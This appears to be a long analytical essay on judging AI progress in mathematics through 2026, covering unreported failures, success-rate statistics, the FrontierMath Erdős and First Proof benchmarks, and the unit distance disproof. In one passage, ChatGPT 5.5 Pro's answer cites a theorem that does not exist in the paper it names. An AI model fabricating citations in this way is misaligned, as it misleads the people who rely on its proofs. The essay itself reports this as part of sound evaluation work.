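The November 20 announcement of the Riemann hypothesis proof included a good deal about how the work went, but not how many attempts failed. In the letter presenting the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, Levent Alpöge writes that he and Claude had worked together for months, starting from two ideas in a simplified setting. He writes that he guided the project from there to the right analogous situation, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The letter's timeline of advances starts with OpenAI's release on October 6 and ends on November 16 with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis.

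A timeline of advances omits the dead ends. The first entry in Alpöge's timeline is a technique from a rival laboratory, so the attempt was not entirely separate from OpenAI's. This makes it hard to decide whether to count the two as fully independent projects.

Alpöge also did not disclose how much computing power he had used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) makes this the main complaint. Its writer, an amateur who had recently spent about $1,300 on AI services for a much smaller mathematical project, points to the size of the output, which was 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and an unpublished draft of more than 250,000 pages. He guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation as his own project, which would put its cost at $1.3 million or more. Even if his guess is wrong, the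 output is too large for one person with an ordinary subscription to have produced in six weeks.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the proof's code and obtained the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Outsiders could not check the number of failed runs in a comparable way, because the records belong to Anthropic.

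In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari (writing as Persiflage, 2026) says that Alpöge, who found the proof, has perhaps done more than any other individual to get new theorems out of AI. Calegari doesn't know how much of that reflects skill and how much reflects better models and more computing power, and suspects some of both. The same doubt applies to Claude's contribution. When an expert succeeds with privileged access to a strong model and a very large budget, we can't tell how much the expertise, the model and the budget each contributed without seeing how others do with only one or two of them.

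On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted on his blog that Alessandro Masullo was working on a different proof. Masullo had a 940-page manuscript that, by his own account, was far from ready. Calegari had heard rumours of such work since about 2017, but most people had not. We can't know how many other unfinished attempts on the hypothesis exist.

### Why the rates are not a trend

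Arranged by date, the counts seem to tell a story of rapid improvement.

| Announcement | Tried | Reported successes | Rate | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's workshop papers, 2025 | 3, from a larger batch | 1 | 33% | Sakana |
| GPT-5 and Erdős problems, October 2025 | Thousands of queries | 10 old proofs, none new | Unknown | OpenAI staff |
| Ivanisvili and Seven's database, January 2026 | Part of a list of over 600 | Mostly easier problems | 1–2% | Outside researchers |
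| Google DeepMind's sweep, early 2026 | 700 | 5 apparently new | 0.7% | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | 500, by rumour | 10 | 2%, by rumour | An unnamed source |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | No count | 1 | Unknown | Nobody |

A success rate depends on the problems as well as the model, and the mathematics rows cover different problems. The difference between about 1% in January and 9.3% in October therefore doesn't establish that ability rose. By the same reasoning, ability would have collapsed between the announcement with the 45% rate and the October release, which nobody believes.

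Success rates can badly mislead when the mix of easy and hard problems changes between tests. Suppose an old model solves 40% of easy problems and 2% of hard ones, and a new model solves 60% and 6%. If developers test the old model on a list in which 90% of the problems are easy, it will solve about 36% of them. If they test the new model on a list in which only 5% are easy, it will solve about 9%. The reported rate falls by three quarters even though the new model is better at both kinds of problem. If the lists were swapped, the improvement would look far larger than it is.

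Nobody knows how the difficulty of OpenAI's 4,000 problems compares with that of the Erdős list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, notes that in earlier successes it was hard to know how significant the solved problems were, or how much effort people had previously put into them. Even within the Erdős list, the problems vary greatly. Bloom helped choose 68 of the more important ones for a later test, and according to Epoch AI he estimated that AI had solved only three to five of that calibre by August 2026.

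Lists of open problems also become harder as models solve the easiest problems and those come off the list. If a model can solve only 12 of 600 problems, it scores 2% on its first pass and zero on its second, when those 12 are gone. A better model may score lower than its predecessor simply because the predecessor had already solved the easy problems.

The definition of success also differs between the counts. OpenAI's 9.3% includes partial results. Google DeepMind's strictest figure counts only answers that are correct, address the intended question and are new. Its 9.0%, from an earlier stage of the count, includes answers to unintended versions of the questions. The 9.3% and 9.0% count different things, so their similarity is not meaningful.

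The attempts also differed in budget. A run equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro is a larger attempt than one query by a volunteer, and the January database combined attempts by many people using models of different strengths.

### What hundreds of hard results can establish

The October release is still good evidence of ability. A poor system would probably solve at least one problem in thousands of attempts, but not 372. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 4,000 problems would solve about 40, and luck would rarely shift that total by more than about 12. To get 372 at that rate, OpenAI would have had to try about 37,000 problems and conceal nine tenths of them.

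The likelihood ratio supports the same conclusion. A result of 372 successes on 4,000 problems is more than 10^30 times as likely if the true rate is 9.3% as it is if the true rate is half that. This calculation assumes that the problems were independent, but some of the papers rely on others in the same release. For example, a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results. If the problems came in groups of ten that succeeded or failed together, the factor would still be about 2,000.

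Counting only the results with a complete Lean proof leaves about 156, or 3.9% of the problems, which is still nearly four times what a system that solves 1% of them would achieve. This rule is harsh, because there is no reason to think that all the other results are false.

The importance of the problems provides a check that doesn't rely on OpenAI's count. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. OpenAI may have hidden any number of failures on more obscure problems, but it can't have tried more than 500 from this list, so it succeeded on at least 18% of those it tried. The ranking is debatable, and the argument works only if whoever made the ranking didn't favour problems they knew AI had solved.

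Mathematicians' reactions also support this. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who had proved the result on the zeta function would have won an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Calegari called it an intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the rest were general proofs.

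Repeated tries could explain some of the successes. A system with a 0.1% chance per try would need about 372,000 tries to produce 372 results, or 93 for each of the 4,000 problems. At $100 a try, that would cost $37 million, which a large AI company could afford. But this would work only if the model had some chance on nearly every problem. The experiments with repeated sampling found that the easy problems are solved first and extra tries then yield less and less. A system that could solve important open problems this way would still be extraordinary, though more expensive to run than it appeared.

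Forecasters were surprised as well. According to Mowshowitz, shortly before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the forecasting website Metaculus estimated that it would be solved in 2035, and as recently as July the estimate had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Still, people who knew that several laboratories were working on hard mathematics did not consider success in 2026 nearly certain, as it would have been if many equal projects had each had a reasonable chance.

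The 2026 results are strong evidence that the systems were highly capable. It is less certain how much better they were than the systems of a year earlier, because nobody has reported running an older model on the same 4,000 problems. OpenAI described its disclosure as statistics about the number of problems attempted. With the full list, including the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve, researchers could run an older model on each problem with the same budget and count how many it solved.

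## Tests on a fixed list of problems

Outsiders can't make a company report the problems its model failed to solve, but they can choose the problems themselves. If testers name 68 conjectures in advance and publish a result for every one, readers can see the failures as well as the successes. Setting a fixed number of tries stops anyone from presenting the best of fifty runs as the only one, and setting a fixed budget keeps a model from looking more able just because someone spent more money on it.

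A model can still succeed by luck on its one try, and whoever picks the problems decides how hard the test is. Testers could also abandon a whole test when the results are dull, which would reintroduce reporting bias.

### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to address Tao's complaint about uncontrolled evidence. They also complained that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems, so nobody could tell when AI first became able to prove a given result. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI released the test on September 1, 2026.

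Bloom picked the conjectures from the open problems on his website. He wanted the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that a human's solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

A model could succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture, and it had to write the argument in Lean. The models had mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. They could tamper with anything on their own machine, but only the text of the proof left it. On a separate machine, a program called Comparator checked that the proof was valid, proved exactly the original statement and assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

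Five models each made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

One of Astra's two solutions was a disproof of #74, which is about colouring the points of a network so that any two joined by a line differ in colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if removing very few lines from any finite part would let that part be coloured with two. Astra showed that three colours always suffice if the permitted number of removals grows slowly enough with the size of the part. The other solution, to #126, was a proof about the primes that divide sums of pairs from a set of whole numbers. The disproof cost $218 and the proof $247. The whole run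 cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

The budget rule excluded what might have been Astra's most famous result. OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so the testers' software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. With the extra money, Astra disproved #1, a 1931 problem that is probably the longest-standing of the open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom left the disproof out of the score because it cost $405 at the real prices, over the $300 limit.

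The correction isn't perfect. When Astra had really spent $300, its budget display showed only about $160, and it might have worked differently if the display had shown that its money was running out. But the case shows why it helps to fix a rule in advance. The rule excluded the disproof of a 95-year-old conjecture because it cost $105 too much, while a company choosing which results to announce would very likely have announced it.

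### Was Astra lucky?

Two solutions against none is a small difference. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good and two of their 136 attempts succeeded, the chance that both successes would be Astra's is (68/136) × (67/135), or about 25%. This is a one-sided *Fisher test*, which calculates how often equal ability would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction. Similarly, a model with a 3% chance of solving each conjecture would solve none of the 68 about one time in eight.

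Comparing Astra with all four rivals together lowers the probability to about 4%, but only for someone who had chosen Astra beforehand. The chance that the same model, whichever it was, would have both successes is about 20%.

Rerunning the successes gives much stronger evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts at most of the conjectures, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around the model. They stress that the results are not a benchmark score. The table combines them with the results of the original run.

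| Conjecture | Successful runs | Cost of each success | Runs left after removing the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 of 5 |
| #126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 of 3 |
| #1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | At most 1 of 3 |
| #548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 | At most two failures |
| #571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 | At most two failures |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None | 0 of 172 |

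The last column matters because the first success is the reason anyone is looking at that problem, so that success should not be counted again as evidence. Without it, Astra solved #74 in all five runs, while the four other models each tried once and failed. If all five models had the same chance on #74, the probability that the five successes in those nine runs would all be Astra's is 1 in 126, or about 0.008. For #126, Astra succeeded in three of three runs and the other models in none of four, which has a probability of 1 in 35, or about 0.03, under the same assumption.

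Astra also found different arguments for the same problem. After what they call a superficial first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of #126 do too. The proofs of #126 also established results of different strengths. A system that depended on one lucky idea would be unlikely to reach the same conclusion with three different arguments.

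#### How far the reruns go

The none out of four combines single attempts by four different models. On #74, Astra succeeded in all five of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in its only one. If the two models were equally able, the one failure in those six attempts would be Sol's one time in six. If Sol had a 50% chance on each of the two problems, it would have missed both a quarter of the time. The reruns are therefore good evidence that Astra is better at these problems than its rivals are on average, but much weaker evidence that it is better than any particular rival.

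The settings also varied. Larger budgets can't be the whole explanation, because every repeat success on #74 and #126 cost less than $300. But a model may plan differently with a larger budget, and the rivals never had the other configurations. There were also few runs, so five successes out of five could come from a true success rate of 60%, and three out of three from a rate of 40%.

Even a hundred reruns of #74 could show only that Astra solves #74 reliably. To predict how it would do on a fresh set of 68 hard conjectures, we need to know how many such problems it can solve. The benchmark result for that is still two problems against none, and the 25% still applies.

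Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics. Astra also came first on the organisation's overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Its lead on the Erdős problems is therefore what one would expect from its results on other tests.

#### Two near-certainties and 56 blanks

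The reruns also help answer Rybin's question of whether a low average means a small chance on every problem or a good chance on a few. Astra's 3% average comes almost entirely from two conjectures, #74 and #126, which it solves nearly every time. If it had a 3% chance on each of the 68 conjectures, the probability of succeeding in all eight repeat runs on those two would be less than one in a trillion.

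Most of the others seem far out of reach at these budgets. Astra had no success in 172 runs on those 56 conjectures, so its average chance per run is probably below 2%. Its chance could be much higher on a few of them, though. If it had a 30% chance per run on one conjecture, it would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

The two conjectures solved once in three runs lie somewhere in between. Apart from the success that drew attention to each one, Astra has only two failed runs on it, which are too few to show whether it could solve the conjecture again. Mathematicians don't need a second proof of #548, a well-known conjecture from 1962, because the first is valid. But anyone estimating Astra's success rate on it would want at least ten more runs.

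All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and the extra runs raised the number of conjectures solved from two to five. The 14 successful runs cost only about $4,600. If Epoch AI had announced the five solutions with the cost of the cheapest successful run for each, the average would have been about $320. Including the failed runs, the average was at least $44,000 per solution. OpenAI's August figure of $2,000 for ten results also counted only successful runs.

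### Ten unpublished problems and four systems

In First Proof, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published, and AI systems answer with ordinary written proofs instead of Lean. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round. The organisers ran all the systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Two or three experts then graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or if its errors were minor enough that the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix them without a second review.

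The combined score of seven out of ten is a best of n with n equal to four, and the individual scores were lower.

| System | Main underlying model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
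| At least one of the four | | 7 | $9,116 |

The four systems' successes overlapped heavily. The UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems, and ProofCouncil passed four of those five and two others. Without overlap, three systems passing two problems each and a fourth passing one would also have given a combined score of seven. No system would then have scored above 20%. If the four systems had succeeded independently at their individual rates, together they would have passed about nine problems. Combining them added little here because three of them relied on the same model and the problems differed in difficulty.

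The organisers limited time but not spending. UCLA's system cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much, with one problem missing from its bill, and passed one more problem. Its passing solutions included one to a probability problem that impressed the referees because it used a new approach. Ranking these systems by score alone would mix software quality with spending.

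Technical faults also affected the scores. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented ProofCouncil from answering the sixth problem, which the other two systems based on GPT-5.5 Pro solved. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave the best system's score as "six or seven". The Princeton team also reported faults that corrupted at least four of its system's calls to the model. With only ten problems, one fault can change a score by ten percentage points, so testers need to decide before the test whether a system may retry a problem after a fault.

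The count also depends on the grading threshold. Two more problems received at least one solution that needed "major revisions", meaning that the approach might work but fixing it would take serious effort. Including these would bring the total to nine out of ten. On the remaining problem, in geometry, none of the four systems produced a solution that met even this lower standard. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer cited a theorem that would have settled the question at once, but the paper it cited contains no such theorem.

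#### The October round

In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems. An updated ProofCouncil, built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, and Astra alone solved seven for $36. Between them, the five systems solved all ten, a combined score that now takes the best of five results on each problem.

Astra solved seven of the ten problems, two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved in June, at less than a third of the cost. Astra may be the better model, but the difference is small for a ten-problem test. If the two systems were equally able and the two sets of problems equally hard, Astra would still lead by two or more about a third of the time. The organisers had also begun deducting points for wrong answers, to encourage systems not to answer when unsure. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't among the five systems tested in October, so the two can't be compared on the same problems.

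The comparison within the October round is much clearer. Astra succeeded on seven of the ten problems, while a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors on all ten. If the two systems were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this large in Astra's favor would have a probability of about 0.0015 under Fisher's exact test. Spending can't explain Astra's advantage, because the Kimi K3 system cost about $2,000, more than fifty times as much as Astra.

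First Proof reports that ProofCouncil answered two more problems correctly than in the previous round, which implies an earlier score of seven. The June referees passed six of its solutions, and the difference is probably due to the answer that ProofCouncil never delivered.

### How the choice of list shapes the score

Testers can make a fixed list as long as they like. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by that time. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. Tsoukalas's team couldn't have favoured easy problems, because it used every statement available.

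Some of the 353 statements were parts or variants of the same problem, so the nine successes concerned only seven problems. The agent unambiguously solved four of them. Whether it solved a fifth depends on how one interprets "density". The other two are still open, because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

The 2.5% rate is close to Astra's 3%, but the two are hard to compare because the problems were selected differently. Volunteers had formalized whatever they liked, including obscure questions, whereas Bloom chose his 68 problems for their difficulty.

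Bloom's list also has biases. Seven of its problems are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), a favourite topic of both Bloom and Erdős. One new idea about Sidon sets could solve all seven, though Bloom would be surprised if one did. Three other entries are rival answers to one question about colouring the plane, so proving one would disprove the other two. The list therefore contains fewer than 68 separate chances to succeed, and results on it are weak evidence about fields that Erdős ignored.

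First Proof selects its problems differently. Before the June round, contributors tried their problems on several public models, and the organisers discarded two because existing papers provided a quick answer. The models in these trials solved none of the ten that remained. This screening could slightly disadvantage the models used in it, since it removes problems they happened to do well on. Gemini 3.1 Pro was included in the trials, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not because it lacked the necessary privacy setting. However, only two problems were discarded, so screening can't account for most of the gap between one pass and five.

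#### Problems that may have no solution

Epoch AI had earlier built another list, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, for much the same reason. Problems that AI fails to solve stay on the public list, so readers can compare the number solved with the total.

Each of the 50 problems on the list requires a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Most open problems require a general proof and don't fit this format. Writing a separate checking program for each problem is also laborious and error-prone. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs for them might have missed correct solutions.

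For some of the problems, the object may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable in the required form, which leaves 30 to 45 that can be solved. A model that solved six would score 12%, but it would have solved between 13% and 20% of the solvable problems. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this by accepting disproofs, and First Proof avoids it by using problems that humans have already solved.

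#### The cost of writing it in Lean

A model could have good mathematical ideas and still score zero on FrontierMath Erdős, because it might find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in an 18-page argument. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem nobody had yet formalized. A model taking the test would have to prove such a theorem from scratch within its $300 budget, although a mathematician can cite it in one line.

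This makes the scores conservative estimates of mathematical ability. It may also distort comparisons, because a model that writes Lean faster can solve more problems on the same budget without being better at mathematics. First Proof doesn't have this problem, but it needed thirty referees to grade 39 solutions, and grading each new system requires finding referees again.

### When the answers become public

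By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. That is 12 more than Epoch AI's own runs had solved by the beginning of September. Many of the solutions came out together in OpenAI's October release.

The 17 can't be compared with Astra's two, because they include solutions from anyone, with or without AI, at any cost and after any number of tries. But the number of problems is still fixed, and everyone can see the 51 that remain open. Bloom estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality. The problems on the list were chosen for their difficulty, so solving a quarter of them in about two months is strong evidence that the best systems had become much more capable. Larger budgets and the attention that the list attracted may explain part of the increase.

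These solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models, which could then solve the problems from memory. That had not happened by October 29. The latest published knowledge cutoff among the models tested by then was June 2026, before any of the solutions were found. For later models, Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing every conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

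Removing the 17 conjectures prevents cheating from memory but discards useful information. The 17 include both conjectures that Astra solved in the benchmark run. On the remaining 51, Astra and GPT-5.5 both score zero, so the difference between them disappears.

Failures on the old problems will still be informative. Epoch AI suggests that if a later model can't solve #74 even with the proof in its training data, that model is presumably weaker at mathematics than Astra was.

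## Whether rivals could have done the same

If the first project to reach a milestone was no better than its rivals, they should soon be able to match it, and some may already have done so without telling anyone. If no rival can match it for years, the first project was probably ahead.

How soon a rival matches the result also matters. Suppose five equal laboratories are working on a problem, and each has a 2% chance of solving it in any week. The first solution takes about ten weeks on average, and the other four laboratories then take about 13 more weeks to find a second. The chance that one of them does so within a week of the first is only 8%. Luck among equal laboratories is therefore a poor explanation when a rival matches a result within days, unless the rival already had the result. More likely, the rival had not been trying, and either its chance of success was high all along or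 the announcement helped.

### Multiple discovery

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 of these *multiples*. Two people or teams had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17, and between five and nine in the rest.

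Merton thought that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would also have been made independently by others if rivals had kept working. Scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them often drop the work, so nobody hears how close they were.

Scientists can differ in ability even when others match each of their discoveries. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made independently. There were about 30 of these other scientists, and none of them matched him on every discovery. Similarly, a laboratory that matches one of a rival's results may still be far weaker overall.

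The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out that chance alone would produce a similar pattern. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four, which is close to Merton's counts. But 368 apples will have only one hand on them. Even when all the pickers are equal, most of the apples that anyone touches have a single picker, so the lack of a match is weak evidence that a winner was special. (Merton and Barber collected known cases and did not sample discoveries at random, so the close fit may be partly a coincidence.)

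### Races to publish a protein

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, leave better records than historians usually have for judging whether two discoveries were the same. They must deposit each finished model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and two teams sometimes deposit models of the same protein at about the same time without knowing about each other. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025) describes how the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to find more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, then checked which team published first and what happened to the other.

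The team that came second was only 2.6% less likely to publish, but it was almost 20% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, and its paper received 21% fewer citations over five years. If the first paper gets 100 citations, the second gets 79, or 44% of the total, so the race is not winner-takes-all.

The 877 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected much worse, guessing on average that they would lose 59% of their citations by being second. They also put their chance of losing a race at 27%, when the true figure was about 3%.

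The 3% counts somewhat against Merton, since it means few teams had a rival finish just ahead of them. But teams that gave up on a protein after a rival published may never have deposited anything, so the archive can't show how many other teams were working on the same proteins.

Finishing first is not always a sign of skill. Teams in the most competitive races uploaded their models two months sooner than teams working on less important proteins, but produced significantly worse models.

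### Two gold scores in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, gave AI laboratories something close to a simultaneous test in 2025. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini Deep Think. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, and both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

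The conditions were similar but not identical. The contest's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Google DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on olympiad questions. Neither company said how much computing power it had used.

OpenAI announced its result two days before Google DeepMind, but that is no evidence that its model was better. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited because the organisers had asked AI laboratories to let the students receive recognition first.

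The equal scores are also weak evidence that the models were equally good. The sixth problem was much harder than the others, and most students scored nothing on it. Any system that could solve the first five but not the sixth would have scored 35, however close it came to solving the last one.

The two results together are better evidence that ability had risen across the field. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's best systems had scored 28 and needed up to three days for some problems. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new competition problems, provided a rough control group by running publicly available models on the 2025 paper. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.

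But the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang soon got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems by making it repeatedly check and revise its answers. At first they gave it short hints on two of the problems. So with the right software around it, a public model could already do part of what seemed new in July.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with carefully chosen spacing gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. That grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

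On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that an internal model had found arrangements of points that disprove the conjecture. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the paper OpenAI released with the announcement, proves that for infinitely many n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

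The model found the disproof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI did not say how many problems the collection contained, but it published the prompt, which another AI had written. The prompt called for a proof or a disproof without indicating which was correct. An automated grader had rated the answer very likely to be right before any person examined it.

OpenAI then reran its models on the problem with different amounts of computing power and published a chart of the success rates. According to the Understanding AI article *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, the internal model solved the problem only half the time, even with the most computing power.

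For a problem that had been open for 80 years, 50% is a high success rate. Four runs at that budget would produce at least one solution about 94% of the time, so the original success did not depend on rare luck. A rival with an equally good model would also have had a very good chance of solving the problem if it had tried. The chart doesn't show how the model did on the rest of the collection, where it may have failed every time.

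#### What Claude Mythos proved

Within days, Anthropic staff said their model Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, several separate copies of the model worked on the problem, then one copy summarised their ideas and passed the summary to further copies. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's.

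Litt's description is accurate, because Erdős's conjecture comes in two strengths. Under the precise version, the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C and all large n. Under the looser version, the exponent only has to approach 1 as n grows. Disproving the looser version is harder, because the exponent has to stay above 1 by a fixed amount.

| Construction | Pairs at unit distance, at least | Disproves the precise version | Disproves the looser version |
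|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid, 1946 | n^(1 + c/log log n) | No | No |
| Write-up on Anthropic's website | n^(1 + c log log log n/log log n) | Yes | No |
| Mythos construction, after optimisation | n^(1 + c/log log log n) | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's model | n^(1 + δ) | Yes | Yes |

The second row comes from *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, which names neither an author nor a model. The third comes from Terence Tao's July 2026 blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, which compares OpenAI's construction with a simpler one from Mythos. The Decoder also reports that Mythos found OpenAI's solution, but the write-up on Anthropic's website proves only the weaker result.

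The weaker result is certainly true. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic wrote a one-page disproof of the precise version. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents a Lean proof of the weaker result from June 11 and notes that it is weaker than OpenAI's theorem.

The weaker result would also have passed OpenAI's test, because the prompt required only the precise version and OpenAI's model proved more than that. A grader who marked answers only as right or wrong would have given both the same mark.

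Tao's comparison also suggests that the order of events was partly accidental. The constructions all take their points from a number system, and they can vary in how many prime numbers they use and in the system's degree, which is how many whole numbers it takes to specify one of its elements. Erdős kept the degree fixed and used more and more primes, OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, and Mythos let both grow together. Tao can easily imagine someone finding the Mythos construction first, as a natural change to Erdős's, and someone else later improving it to OpenAI's.

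Understanding AI reports that soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, a public model, could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint.

### What the follower knows

The conjecture was still open when OpenAI's model started on it, but anyone who tried after May 20 knew that somebody had already found a counterexample. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, simplifies OpenAI's proof and includes comments from nine mathematicians. One of them, Timothy Gowers, tries to work out how much a hint like this helps.

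Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because without the hints the experts could try all 2^k possible series. His first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. Gowers thinks this hint is worth more than one bit, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof, because most mathematicians believed the conjecture. He had thought about the problem a little himself, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

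The standard formula for the information in a surprising fact is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability someone gave it beforehand. A mathematician who thought the conjecture had a 5% chance of being false would gain 4.3 bits from learning that it was false. If she had been dividing her effort in proportion to her beliefs, she could now put 20 times as much of it in the right direction.

The hint helps a solver less if it was already looking mainly for a counterexample. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that OpenAI's model spent a significant majority of its recorded reasoning on that search. If the share was four fifths, being told the answer would have increased its useful effort by only a quarter. A rival model that divided its effort the same way would have gained just as little.

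Knowing the right direction is also not enough to find the proof. Before OpenAI's model found a counterexample, Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one using number systems whose degree stayed below a fixed limit. He had thought of letting the degree grow but considered it a daunting approach that often fails. Sawin explains that nothing encouraged people to try it, because the natural calculation with any fixed number system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there is no sign that a higher degree would help.

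Melanie Matchett Wood gives more weight to the hint. She believes that if someone had assembled experts like the nine a month earlier and asked them to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time the nine spent studying OpenAI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Her claim is hard to test now that all nine have read the answer. Tsimerman's failed attempt counts a little against it, though he worked alone and only briefly.

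#### Encouragement

An AI model may do better when its prompt suggests that a problem has a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two of the first people to solve Erdős problems with AI, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to word their prompts so that the problem seemed easier than it was.

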